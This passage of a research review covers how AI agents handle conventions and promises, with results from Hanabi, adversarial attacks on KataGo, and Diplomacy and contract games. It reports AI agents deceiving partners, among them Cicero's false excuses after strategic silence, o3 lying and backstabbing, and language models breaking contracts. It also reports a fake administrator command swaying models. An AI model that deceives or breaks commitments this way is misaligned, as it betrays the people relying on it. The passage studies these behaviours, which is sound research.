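They also paired the higher levels with level 1, whose hints do not follow this convention. The higher-level agents kept playing cards right after a colour hint. These plays failed 4.6% of the time for level 2 and 13.3% for level 5, compared with 1% or less when the agents played with copies of themselves. Level 1's hints often happened to mark playable cards, which probably limited the damage. Even so, a level 1 agent with a level 5 partner averaged 19.33, a lower score than two level 1 agents get together.

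These scores give a rough estimate of when an agent does better by relying on conventions. Suppose a share q of an agent's future partners are level 1 and the rest are level 5. A level 5 agent can expect 24.16 − 4.83q points per game, and a level 1 agent 19.33 + 1.76q. These are equal when q is about 0.73, so level 5 is the better choice unless nearly three-quarters of partners play literally. The seller in the earlier example had to start guarding once a quarter of buyers refused to pay, because it lost three times as much by trusting a bad buyer as it gained by trusting a good one. In Hanabi, the gain from trusting is larger than the loss, at least while the literal partners mean well.

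### Blocking the conventions

The gap shows where agents take risks that literal information doesn't justify, but not how much their score depends on those plays. To measure this, Fukushima and Puphal stepped in whenever level 5 was about to play a card in a chosen situation, ruling out that move and making the agent take its next-best action. They used the same 1,000 decks with and without the block.

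Stopping both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays happened a turn later and were still about as safe, so the hint had kept its meaning and the agents mostly lost time. When the researchers banned playing any card known only by its colour, the agents lost 5.77 points and the gap fell to +3.5.

Any block disrupts play, whether or not the forbidden move relied on a convention. As a control, the researchers also blocked plays at random, regardless of the situation, at rates matched to the targeted blocks. When they divided the agents' plays into narrower situations, blocking plays in the one that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, while equally frequent random blocks lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 was too small to separate clearly from chance. Blocking plays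 in three situations with little or no gap lowered the score about as much as random blocks did, as expected.

The agents lost a total of 0.77 points when the eight situations that contributed most were blocked separately, and 1.84 points when they were blocked together. With only one blocked, the agents could use the information in another way, but blocking all eight removed many of those alternatives. A test that removes one convention at a time can therefore greatly understate an agent's dependence on conventions. The researchers did not retrain the agents after blocking their moves, and retraining would probably have reduced the losses.

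### Learning the symmetries, or describing the game in words

Other-Play needs a programmer to list the game's symmetries, and it overlooks conventions unrelated to them. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) let agents learn a broader set of relabellings, which may change the course of the game as long as they turn the best self-play policies into others that score equally well. For example, two joint actions might lead to the same total reward, but one gives it immediately and the other a step later. The actions are not interchangeable under the rules, but two teams could each settle on a different one, and agents from those teams could then fail when paired with each other.

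Each agent first trains several self-play policies, then searches for relabellings that preserve their scores, and finally trains with Other-Play using those relabellings. In Hanabi, agents with 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64 with separately trained partners, compared with 8.61 for agents that used all 120 colour rearrangements and 4.02 for plain self-play agents. The 8.61 is much lower than the Other-Play scores in the earlier studies, which used a different underlying training method, so the benefit of colour symmetries seems to depend heavily on that method.

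In one kitchen from OvercookedV2, the learned relabellings raised the average score with strangers from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the score with an agent's own partner from about 162 to 28.

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, kept ordinary self-play but changed how the game is presented to the agent. Their agent, R3D2, uses a small language model to read a text description of the cards and hints, whereas earlier agents received a long string of ones and zeros. It scores each possible action from a short text such as "reveal blue". R3D2 did about as well with separately trained copies as with its own partner, and it cooperated with agents trained by other methods. A single version can play games with two to five players.

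The researchers think the text helps because swapping two colours changes only a few words, so the agent treats equivalent positions alike without being told about the symmetry. A version that read the text but chose from a fixed list of actions cooperated less well, so how the agent represents its actions matters too. These results show that self-play does not always lead to private codes, even though it doesn't directly reward agents for avoiding them.

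### What a hostile partner could still do

All these methods prepare an agent for a partner who uses different signals, but not for one who has different goals. The Hanabi experiments don't test the second case because both players always receive the same score, so they don't show how well the methods would protect an agent from exploitation.

If Alice wants the team to fail and Bob is a level 5 agent, she can name the colours of cards that don't fit and let him play them. Three such plays end the game with a score of zero. The 13.3% failure rate with level 1 came from a partner who was trying to help, so a saboteur who picked the worst hints could presumably make the team fail far more often. A level 1 agent would wait until it knew enough about the card, so the customary meaning of the hint wouldn't mislead it.

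Alice can still ruin the game in other ways, by playing three bad cards herself or discarding the only 5 of each colour. Level 1 has no defence against this. The method makes it sceptical about what past moves imply, but it still plans on the assumption that its partner will play sensibly from now on.

Its scepticism also works unusually well in Hanabi because the game's rules ensure that every hint is literally true. Alice can't call a red card green. No such rule binds a buyer who writes "I will pay on Friday", so a seller who understands exactly what the sentence means still doesn't know whether the buyer will pay.

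If the seller were a level 1 agent, it would treat the buyer's promise as random and ignore it. It would still ship the goods first, because off-belief learning assumes that both sides share a reward, and a seller rewarded on the combined gain does best by shipping first even if the buyer never pays. Hu and colleagues leave games in which the players' interests differ to future work.

The same limit applies to zero-shot coordination more generally. Wolski and colleagues describe a problem in which all the agents pursue the same objective and their designers have agreed on a training method in advance. A counterpart bound only by the written rules need not share that objective or be trained by that method.

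Success at zero-shot coordination may make an agent easier to exploit. If separate runs of off-belief learning produce nearly the same policy, anyone who knows the method can train a copy and study which hints it acts on. With an agent that uses a private code, an opponent would first have to discover the code. This is weak protection, because an opponent that can play the agent many times may learn to exploit it by trial and error, as Timbers and colleagues showed.

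## The Go program that passed too early

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a weak program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. It won nearly every game when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. KataGo was trained by self-play, which ought to have made it hard to exploit because it had met hostile opponents from the start. Go players disagreed about whether these wins were real or a quirk of how computers count the score.

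### How a game of Go ends

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it. Either player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring used in these experiments, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

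Most games end with some "dead" stones on the board, which their owner could not save if play went on. People agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they can't agree, they ask a referee or play on until the matter is clear.

Computers can't easily negotiate like this, so programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. A dead stone still earns its owner a point, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

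Suppose Black holds a corner worth 70 points and has 20 dead stones scattered over the rest of the board. White has 60 stones there, and the remaining 211 points are empty but touch stones of both colours. Leaving out White's bonus, the two methods give opposite results:

| Method of counting | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People remove the dead stones first | 70 | 291 |
| Tromp-Taylor counts the board as it stands | 90 | 60 |

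White could capture the stray stones and win easily under either method, but only if the game continues.

### A corner and some stray stones

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo normally also runs a search, measured in "visits" per move, that tries out possible continuations before it chooses a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without any search, and that with more than about 128 visits KataGo is better than any human.

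The attacking program, the pass-adversary, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an older, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the resulting strategy. The pass-adversary takes a corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and leaves weak stones scattered there. KataGo passes before capturing them. The pass-adversary passes too, and the game ends in a position like the one in the table.

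The pass-adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But it plays Go poorly, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it by a large margin.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move before the end, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

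A small amount of search removes most of the problem. In one test, the pass-adversary won every game when KataGo used no search, but only 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move. A slower version of the adversary, which simulated KataGo's search as well as its network, won 88% of games at eight visits and 8% at sixteen. People rarely run KataGo with so little search, so this attack posed little practical danger.

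### The argument over the rules

In a discussion titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* on the web forum LessWrong, several Go players called the result a technicality. They argued that KataGo had correctly judged the stray stones to be dead, and that in a game between people, KataGo's side would either have been awarded the win or have played on until it captured them. One critic compared the experiment to announcing that five stones in a row wins and then beating a program that had never been given the rule.

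Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had set it to use them. KataGo's training varied the rules from game to game and included the current rules in the network's input. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that the exact rules of the experiment accounted for a few per cent of the training data, or 10 or even 20% if one includes rule sets that differ only in details irrelevant to the attack. No other rule set was more common. KataGo also has an option that makes it pass sooner to please human opponents, but the researchers had switched it off.

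Some critics then pointed out that KataGo was trained on a modified version of Tromp-Taylor, which automatically removes certain dead stones. The experiment used the same modification, but it didn't help KataGo because it applies only when the surrounding stones are "pass-alive", meaning that the opponent could not capture them even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's stones were not that secure when it passed, so it also lost under the rules it was trained on. At least one critic withdrew the objection after checking this definition.

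Another commenter argued that KataGo had been given the rule but may have had little chance to learn what it meant in such positions. The commenter also reported that Wu had examined the published games and found that the network tended to pass, but that even a tiny amount of search prevented this. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo improved more gradually with search, but both findings suggest that it can apply the rule once it searches what follows from a pass.

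### Whether KataGo was relying on a convention

According to the critics, KataGo follows the human custom of treating dead stones as dead, and its opponent takes advantage by sticking to the written rules. That would make KataGo like the seller in the earlier example, who expects to be paid.

The evidence for this is weak. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a computer scored the games, so no opponent ever conceded dead stones out of courtesy. If one copy had passed too early in this kind of position, the other could have won by passing too, and training would have discouraged the mistake.

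Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the pass-adversary creates positions very unlike those in KataGo's training. A copy of KataGo would have had little reason to scatter hopeless stones, because they waste moves against an opponent that deals with them properly. In another test, an older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that played random moves. Random moves produce very strange positions without deliberately exploiting a custom.

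Something like a convention may still have played a part. KataGo's training rules often made it safe to leave dead stones on the board, because the stones were removed automatically. The network may have carried this habit over to similar-looking positions where the stones still counted. Even then, the habit would have come from the scoring rules and not from an expectation about how an opponent would behave. Researchers could test this by showing the network the same positions under different rule settings and checking whether its inclination to pass changes.

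The case therefore supports a broader explanation better than the one based on convention. Like the Overcooked agents that failed when plates lay in unusual places, KataGo responded poorly to a situation that rarely or never affected its results in training.

### A repair and a second attack

To stop the early passes, Wang and colleagues added a rule by hand that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result. In practice, this meant it could pass only when all its legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 games in one test and all 1,600 in another.

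Because of the ban, KataGo now plays on long after a game against an ordinary opponent is decided, which people find frustrating. The ban also creates a new weakness. In a position called a *seki*, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The repaired KataGo had to move, which in one example turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. A newly trained opponent learned to set up such positions regularly.

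The researchers also repeated their attack on the repaired program, this time increasing KataGo's search as training went on. The resulting cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. Against the unrepaired version, it won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, roughly a hundred times as much as the pass-adversary took.

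The cyclic adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A human amateur would easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring. The captured stones are removed from the board, so there is no dispute about scoring and the attack doesn't depend on any custom.

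People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that in July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Shin had a two-stone head start and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. The contrast suggests that KataGo's general strength does little to protect it from the trick, although the two opponents were different versions of the program.

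In a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. The shortcut would pass information about nearby empty points from stone to stone and give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. It presumably fails when the stones form a ring, and rings are so rare in self-play that training does little to correct it.

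### Defences since then

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original cyclic adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

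Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a defence that stops only known attacks is of little use against an opponent that can adapt.

One of their defences was a longer arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained an attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the original network's design had caused the trouble with rings, the transformer should have avoided it.

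| Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | not listed | 78% |

All these attackers used some form of ring. The researchers used a different attacker for each version, so the higher figures for May 2024 don't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. The transformer result makes the network design an unlikely cause, which leaves self-play as a likely one.

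The arms race produced programs that could beat nearly every earlier attacker, but the final program still lost to new variants that look much the same to a person. This suggests that it had learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common. It also seems to have lost some general strength, since it lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Attack used 18 times as much computing power as defence, which limited how many attacks the program could practise against.

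Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings, which they exploited with the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently counting on capturing one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a dead group of the opponent's stones comes back to life. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but it became much less effective with more search. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, attributes this to the trap taking only two or three moves. As with the early pass, KataGo had trained with the relevant rule and still misjudged its consequences.

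None of the three defences withstood a newly trained attacker, even though Go should be one of the easier games to defend. Players have a limited choice of moves, and a program can guard against an exploiter without getting worse against anyone else. A seller who guards against bad buyers, by contrast, may lose good ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest training with a much wider range of attacks, using methods that maintain a population of strategies, or letting the program keep learning while an opponent looks for weaknesses.

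KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These are gains in ordinary playing strength, and KataGo was already very strong when the cyclic adversary first beat it. The earlier transformer program was smaller and weaker than the new networks, so its defeat doesn't show how they would do against the adversary, but the change of design alone probably didn't remove the weakness.

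## Broken promises in the game Diplomacy

Diplomacy gives players good reasons to make promises and to break them. Seven players each command a European great power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, a player can keep one army or fleet for each centre they hold, and whoever gets 18 centres wins. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an army can drive another out of a province only with the support of a second unit, which may belong to another player.

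Before each round of moves, the players talk, mostly in private. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. The rules don't require anyone to keep their promises. If Germany promises to support a French attack on Belgium, France sends its army from Burgundy and learns only afterwards whether Germany kept its word, by which time a German army may be in Burgundy.

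### Deals that the software enforces

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied such promises between programs in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). They started with agents that had learned to play the silent version of the game, in which nobody may talk, by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each had a policy that suggested moves and a network that estimated every player's chance of winning. The researchers froze both and added a way to negotiate.

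The agents negotiate through contracts, which restrict what two players may do on the next turn. In one version of the experiment, the only contract available is peace, under which neither side may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and offers peace if it improves the agent's chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both sides offer it.

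In the other version, a contract fixes every order that both players will give. Each agent proposes one contract to each of the others, then chooses a single contract from all those that involve it. Two agents have a deal only if they choose each other's company on the same terms, so a greedy proposal usually fails. Agents therefore look for the deal with the highest value of

(own chance with the deal − own chance without it) × (partner's chance with it − partner's chance without it)

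The agents choose deals using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory for dividing the gains from an agreement, which favors the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. A deal that adds 6 percentage points to one side's chance of winning and 1 to the other's scores 6, while a deal that adds 3 to each scores 9. Each gain is measured against that side's chance of winning without the deal, when it might still have found another partner. The agents estimate that chance by simulating the other negotiations.

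Agents that negotiate win more often as long as the software enforces their contracts. In games that mixed negotiators with otherwise identical agents that couldn't negotiate, the negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often when they could agree on exact moves and up to 1.56 times as often when they used peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

### What breaking a deal pays

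Kramár and colleagues then stopped enforcing the contracts and introduced agents that break them. A "simple deviator" signs contracts and then chooses its moves as if it had signed nothing. A "conditional deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and compares the estimated value of its best available move with that of its best move that honours all its contracts. It breaks a contract if doing so gives it even a slightly better chance of winning.

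The simple deviator won clearly more often than agents that always kept their deals, and the conditional deviator won two to three times as often as those agents. A deviator that won three times as often would, when playing against six honest agents, win a third of the games that didn't end in a draw, compared with a seventh if all seven players won equally often.

The honest agents are easy to exploit because they plan their own moves around the orders their partner has promised. They also have no memory of earlier breaches, so a deviator can cheat the same partner turn after turn. The researchers had programmed this trust in for a game where contracts were binding, and the agents' learned components stayed frozen. The experiment therefore measures how much misplaced trust hurts an agent, but it doesn't show how an agent comes to trust.

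### Agents that punish

The researchers tested two defences. Both kinds of defensive agent keep their own contracts and behave exactly like the honest agents until somebody breaks a deal with them. One kind, the "binary negotiator", then refuses all further deals with that player. The other, the "sanctioning agent", goes after the player who cheated it. For the rest of the game it picks the moves with the highest value of

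own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

The researchers set α to 1, so that lowering the deviator's chance of winning counts as much as raising the agent's own. Suppose one move leaves the sanctioning agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 30%, while another leaves them with 16% and 22%. The first move scores −10 (20 − 30) and the second −6 (16 − 22). The agent picks the second, which lowers its own chance by 4 percentage points and the deviator's by 8.

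Refusing further deals greatly reduced the conditional deviators' advantage and in some line-ups removed it. Sanctioning worked even better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent.

A conditional deviator is a fairly easy opponent for these defences, though, because it cheats at the first small gain and is then at a disadvantage for the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a more patient "learned deviator", which keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from cheating is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tested many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one learned deviator against six sanctioning agents. The table gives the results for the best settings.

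| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Deviator's wins compared with a sanctioning agent's | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it cheated | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it cheated | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7% is tiny. Leaving out draws, the deviator would win about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent 14.3%. The deviator won over half the games in which it cheated, but cheating doesn't fully explain those wins, because it waited to cheat until the others could do little in response. People sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

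### What punishing costs

An agent that sanctions cheaters loses nothing among honest players, because nobody triggers the sanction. Once somebody cheats, the punisher sacrifices some of its own chance of winning for the rest of the game. In the example above, the punisher and the deviator together lose 12 points, and the other five players gain these points without giving anything up.

Every player benefits if cheaters expect punishment, but each would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of agents that punish cheaters is only nearly stable. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking deals themselves, and an agent loses more by punishing as more players cheat. The researchers suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, might help sustain punishment.

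Unlike the seller who shipped goods before payment, these agents also never have to wonder whether a partner misunderstood the agreement. A contract lists exactly which orders would break it, and everyone sees the orders after each turn. With vaguer promises, one honest mistake could start a feud, because the punishment lasts until the end of the game.

### A friendly signal and a convenient silence

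Meta introduced two stronger Diplomacy programs in 2022. Diplodocus plays the silent version, and Cicero plays the full game, negotiating in ordinary language. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, includes an account of both programs by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero.

People who play the silent game signal with their moves. In one game Diplodocus, playing Italy, invaded a home centre of Zijlstra, who was playing Austria. Players usually treat this as an act of war. Diplodocus then repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian units that didn't need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate, accepted, and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus attacked at once and did crippling damage. It may not have planned this from the start. It may have had good reasons to cooperate until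 the opening appeared, and one game recalled from memory isn't enough to tell. Either way, Zijlstra lost by relying on a signal that didn't bind Diplodocus.

Cicero's designers made its messages match its plans, partly because a player caught lying finds it hard to win trust again, but Cicero could still mislead players through silence and false excuses. When it planned to attack somebody, it produced honest messages about the attack, but a filter rejected them because sending them would have hurt its position, so the victim heard nothing. In the next round, Cicero would often apologize for not having seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people in its training data often wrote this after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't use it twice on the same person.

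USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports a study in which Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than human players, and also harder to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that it doesn't react much to what other players say. People lied to Cicero more once they recognized it as an AI. An agent that pays little attention to promises loses little when they are broken, but it also misses some of the gains that negotiation brought in the DeepMind experiments.

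### Telling false offers from honest ones

A player who wants those gains could try to identify the false offers. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's estimates of how well each player is doing to build a lie detector. For each proposal it calculates three quantities:

- the *bait*, which is what the recipient would gain by agreeing if the sender kept the promise
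- the *switch*, which is what the recipient would lose if the sender broke it
- the *edge*, which is what the sender would gain from the recipient's agreeing and being betrayed

A small network combines these with the wording of the message. The researchers tested the network on games between people who had marked their own lies, which made up about 5% of all messages.

In a sample of 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, mostly because they contained no definite proposal for it to evaluate. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught about 44 lies when the researchers asked it directly, but it also flagged 412 honest messages. A player who followed its advice would distrust nearly half of all honest messages. In a second set of games, people checked the detector's warnings against the orders that followed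 and found that 73% of the warnings were correct.

### Language models that disarmed in front of an attacker

In ordinary Diplomacy one player's gain is always another's loss, so lasting peace among all seven players makes little sense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring to make peace worthwhile. Each year, players receive a point for every supply centre they own beyond their number of military units, so a player with five centres and two units gets three points. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible over a fixed number of years. Everyone does well if everyone disarms, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

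Language models of the time played all seven countries in ten-year games, with three rounds of messages per turn. Most models reduced their forces over time. GPT-4 had the best overall result, and both it and Claude 2.0 did better than players who gave random orders.

To measure exploitability, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the players with an exploiter. It began by playing as GPT-4 did and disarmed with the rest. When the other players were down to ten units in total, or after three years at the latest, it switched to a program trained by reinforcement learning for ordinary Diplomacy and started to conquer. Once an exploiter held more than ten centres, or with two years left, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarmed and collected its points. The score was

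exploitability = exploiter's points − the same country's average points when all seven played the tested model

and the researchers reported the highest figure among the few countries or pairs of countries that they tried.

One exploiter could profit alone. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but had to share it, and their score was lower because it counted only the less successful partner's gain. The scores are rough because each line-up of exploiters played each model only once, and, as in the Go experiments, they are only lower bounds.

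The models were trusting in both their messages and their reasoning. They continued to disarm while a neighbour was plainly attacking, and kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the fighting had started. They also failed to place their units where they could defend each other, so a suspicious model with the same poor tactics might have lost its supply centres too.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map, early disarmament can be stable if the other players jointly seize the centres of anyone who attacks. In theory, then, players of this game can be peaceful without being credulous. The language models, however, rarely tried to organize a common defence, so an attacker had little to fear.

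### A public contest and a controlled one

In June 2025 the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, in which language models played ordinary Diplomacy against each other for an online audience. Eighteen models took part, seven at a time, and each could send up to five messages per round of negotiation. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) mentions dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each.

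On Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the makers wrote that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. The company Every also describes Claude models as often choosing peace over victory. These are impressions from a public demonstration in which the models faced varying opponents, so the results can't separate the effect of a model's honesty from that of its skill or its opponents. They do suggest that a promise from one model can be much more reliable than the same promise from another.

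Members of the project later ran more controlled games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) always had the tested model play France and the small model Devstral play the other six countries. For four models, they used GPT-4o to pick out promises in the messages and check whether the next orders kept them. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
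|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10% | 30% | 23% | 25% |
| Not to attack | 19% | 49% | 29% | 34% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support a unit | 66% | 72% | 76% | 74% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence may explain part of this pattern. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to support a unit, and the researchers had found that invalid support orders were common. They counted a promise as broken even if the model merely failed to act on it. Such a failure hurts the partner whether or not it was deliberate, but it is exploitation only if the model meant to break its promise.

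The same experiments cast some doubt on o3's reputation as a schemer. The other players still regarded it favourably even when it had a large army. In games without talk, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With talk, the lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. Kimi K2 may also gain more from talking, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

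Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily lies work on a model. They set up a position in which all the other countries, played by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and honest appeals to reason, empathy or fairness hardly ever did. Messages containing a fake administrator's command succeeded 31% of the time. The test counted any improvement on "enemy" as success, whether or not the country changed its orders, so these figures measure professed attitudes more than play.

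### Whether newer models are still so trusting

No published Diplomacy experiment seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 against an exploiter, so it is unclear whether they would still believe in an invader's good intentions.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies another conquest game. Players have secret objectives and can make private, non-binding deals. Language-model agents accepted 67.6% of deals without making a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people, and people were significantly less reliable partners. An agent that accepts most deals as offered seems vulnerable to partners who often break them, though it may accept a deal without trusting it and still guard its borders.

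The researchers also used their findings to write new negotiating instructions for the agents, which raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. At least some of the agents' weakness therefore came from how they negotiated by default, not from a lack of ability. The 2023 models lost their supply centres because they didn't expect others to act selfishly. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in every one-round social dilemma, so newer models can act selfishly themselves, but this doesn't show whether they expect others to do the same.

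## Contracts between AI agents, kept, broken and enforced

In the Diplomacy experiments, a contract covered one turn and listed exact orders, so software could enforce it and everyone could see a breach. Business contracts are usually written in ordinary language and run for weeks or months. If nobody enforces such a contract, it is only a convention, and a rule-only counterpart can break it whenever it would benefit. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested how three recent language models behave under contracts like this.

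### A contract as a limit on behaviour

Sajja and Zimmermann treat a contract as a restriction on how the two parties may act. Write C = 1 if everything that happens over the life of the contract satisfies its terms, and C = 0 otherwise. Two policies π and σ, one for each party, comply with the contract if

P(C = 1 | π, σ) ≥ 1 − ε

The researchers set ε to 0.05, which allows for a one in twenty chance of failure through bad luck.

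They then define three model players, which are programs computed from formulas and not language models. As before, U(π, σ) is what policy π earns on average with partner σ. The *complier* earns as much as it can within the contract, on the assumption that its partner σ keeps the contract too:

complier = the π with the highest U(π, σ) for which P(C = 1 | π, σ) ≥ 1 − ε

The *exploiter* is a best response to a complier and ignores the contract:

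exploiter = the π with the highest U(π, complier)

The *conditional complier* changes its policy once, if at all:

conditional complier = complier until it sees its partner break the contract, then a best response to an exploiter

The exploiter is a counterpart that follows only the written rules. The conditional complier is a strict conditional cooperator, because it never forgives a breach. Unlike the sanctioning agents in Diplomacy, it gives up nothing to punish a cheat.

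### Eleven weeks of catering

In the game ContractSim, a customer with $200 buys pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The two negotiate for up to 50 rounds. If they agree, the customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and cooks in the five even-numbered ones. They cannot talk or renegotiate after signing, and the game imposes no penalty for a breach. In the most unpredictable versions, ingredient prices vary at random, the caterer receives anywhere from half to all of the ingredients it paid for, and leftover stock spoils, none of which the customer can see.

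The customer pays in week 1, before the caterer has cooked anything, so the caterer can take that money and do nothing. The customer's last payment is due in week 11, after all the food has arrived, so the customer can keep the food and not pay.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. Their contracts were fairly efficient in environments without randomness. In one of the two most unpredictable environments, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. None of the contracts had a contingency clause, which sets out what happens if something goes wrong.

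Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 contracts themselves so that they could study how agents carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them. The contracts covered six environments, five levels of difficulty and six combinations of contingency clauses. The language models carried them out with the three programmed players as partners. Of the 4,860 games, 3,240 included a language model and the rest matched the programmed players with each other.

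### Breaking contracts with partners who keep them

The table shows the results with a conditional complier as the partner. "Broke first" is the share of games in which the player broke the contract before its partner did. The customer's payoff is the money it has left plus the value of the food.

| Player | As customer: broke first | As customer: payoff | As caterer: broke first | As caterer: profit |
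|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 347.1 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 355.8 | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 366.1 | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 343.8 | 2.8% | 49.0 |

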